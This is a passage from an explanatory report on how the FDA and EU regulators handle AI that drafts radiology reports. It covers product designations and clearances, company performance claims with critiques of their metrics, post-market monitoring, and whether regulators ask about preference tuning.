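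Innolitics, a consultancy, strongly favors lighter requirements before approval in exchange for monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before approval tests one version of a model on one group of patients, while monitoring continues as the model and the patients change. It also argues that costly early studies can bankrupt a company before it has anything to sell. Its clients would benefit from lighter requirements, but its point about changing models is good.

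The FDA has been skeptical of a stronger version of this argument. In April 2026, it refused to exempt some radiology software for detection, diagnosis and triage from premarket review, and it rejected proposals to rely on manufacturers' own monitoring plans instead. The agency cited variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The August paper asks about shifting part of the burden, so the two positions are compatible, but the limits the FDA cited still apply.

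Counting edits and later corrections is a poor way to monitor draft reports, because both can become rarer simply because radiologists check less carefully. Having independent radiologists reread a random sample is better, and a large provider could do it. If 1% of signed reports had a serious error, reviewing about 2,300 reports before an update and 2,300 after it would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2%. For a provider producing 37,000 drafts a day, each sample would be about 6% of one day's output.

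RAPS's *GenAI*, from a professional society for regulatory staff, reports more than 500 public comments with widely varying advice. The American College of Radiology asked for risk controls that depend on context and for clinical monitoring, according to Targeted News Service. The American Medical Association also called for risk-based oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes, with refinements, but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment.

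Groups can agree on "risk-based" rules and still disagree about who should do the monitoring. Healthcare Dive reported that when the FDA asked earlier about tracking AI devices in use, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, and device companies opposed new requirements.

### A designation is not a clearance

Three report-drafting products received the FDA's Breakthrough Device designation in 2026. The designation gives a company priority access to the agency and is meant to speed up review, but it doesn't allow the company to sell the device. The usual route to market for AI in radiology is 510(k) clearance, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

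| Product | What it does | US status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cognita's chest X-ray model | Drafts findings for a report | Designated in March; in use under a research protocol |
| Aidoc's First Read | Drafts report text from chest X-rays | Designated in June |
| Harrison.ai's draft reporting software | Drafts reports from current and earlier images and the patient's history | Designated in November; investigational |
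| DeepHealth's Chest XRay | Detects and marks suspected abnormalities | Cleared in September |

In September, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. However, Innolitics describes a December 2025 clearance for UpDoc, whose software uses a language model to converse but a fixed protocol to make decisions. For that reason, the FDA may not count it as generative AI.

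*Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes DeepHealth's FDA clearance as reportedly one of the first for chest X-ray software derived from a foundation model. But the product is detection software, as *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) also reports, so the FDA could assess it much like earlier detectors.

Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) describes First Read's output as preliminary text. Harrison.ai's press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), states that only 16% of designated devices have received marketing authorization. A designation is therefore far from a guarantee of authorization, although some of the other devices are still in development and may yet be authorized.

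Harrison.ai also reports that its drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study, and that they contained 63% of the abnormalities an unaided radiologist had missed. These are company figures, and the 63% figure doesn't count findings that the radiologist caught and the draft missed.

Cognita's models are already widely used. Its parent company, Mosaic Clinical Technologies, reports in *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* that they had drafted reports for nearly 8 million exams by October 22, 2026. At the recent daily rate, a year's total would equal about a quarter of the 55 million exams that the Radiology Partners network reads annually. Mosaic tracks how often radiologists keep or change the drafted findings and how long they take to sign, partly to detect over-reliance.

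The company also tested the models on 237,905 exams that radiologists had already read without AI. Radiologists who didn't know the source of each finding reviewed a sample and judged 91.2% of the chest X-ray drafts free of errors, compared with 83.0% of the original reports. On X-rays of the abdomen, bones and joints, 3.7% of the drafts had a clinically significant error, compared with 6.5% of the originals. If these results hold up, the models are far better than most in published audits.

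Mosaic's headline figure, an average of about 40% "enhanced detection", needs careful interpretation because it doesn't account for findings the models missed. It counts confirmed findings that the models reported and the original radiologists didn't. Values above 100% for some conditions suggest that the count is expressed as a percentage of the radiologists' findings. If radiologists had found 100 pneumothoraxes, a model that found 60 of those and 40 others would then score 40%, despite missing 40 that the radiologists found.

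The company also reports efficiency gains of more than 27% on CT and 31% on X-rays. That comparison includes only radiologists who had read at least 50 drafted exams, so it may leave out those who tried the drafts and disliked them.

### The European Union

In the EU, independent organizations called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk medical devices. In November 2026, a2z Radiology AI announced that a notified body had certified a2z-Drafter, which helps draft reports from CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis. The device is in Class IIb, the second-highest of the four main risk classes. It does not have FDA clearance.

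The certified software detects 182 specified findings and produces a structured list, which a hospital's reporting system can turn into draft text. According to one of its founders, the company tested each finding against criteria set in advance. This is essentially the approach for single-finding software, repeated 182 times. The fixed list limits what the software can report, but it gives regulators something definite to measure. The certification therefore doesn't show that European rules have solved the problem of open-ended output.

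The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, including risk management and human oversight. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, which include medical devices. Until then, makers still have to comply with medical device law.

### Does anyone ask how a model was tuned?

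No regulator appears to require a company to disclose how it preference-tuned a model. The closest proposal is the FDA's master file, in which the developer of a foundation model could give the agency confidential information for device makers to refer to. Innolitics lists the suggested contents, which include the architecture, the sources of training data, known failures in healthcare and a commitment to announce updates. The list doesn't include preference data or reward functions, and filing would be voluntary. But in 2024 the FDA's advisers wanted applications to describe the model and how the company developed it, according to RAPS, and that description could include tuning.

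Retesting is a little closer to a requirement. A maker already needs a new FDA review if a change to a cleared device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, unless the agency approved a plan for that change in advance. Another round of preference tuning could easily be such a change. The discussion paper raises the possibility of repeating the original benchmarks after a change, and separately raises the question of what should happen when the foundation model's developer makes the change.

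Repeating the benchmarks would help only if they measure what tuning can damage, such as the detection of real lesions in Gurram's DPO experiments or the usefulness of the model's confidence statements in the reinforcement learning runs by Xie and colleagues.

Disclosure would also help regulators choose a fair test. If a reviewer knew that a company had tuned its model using GREEN, for example, they could ask for results on a different measure.
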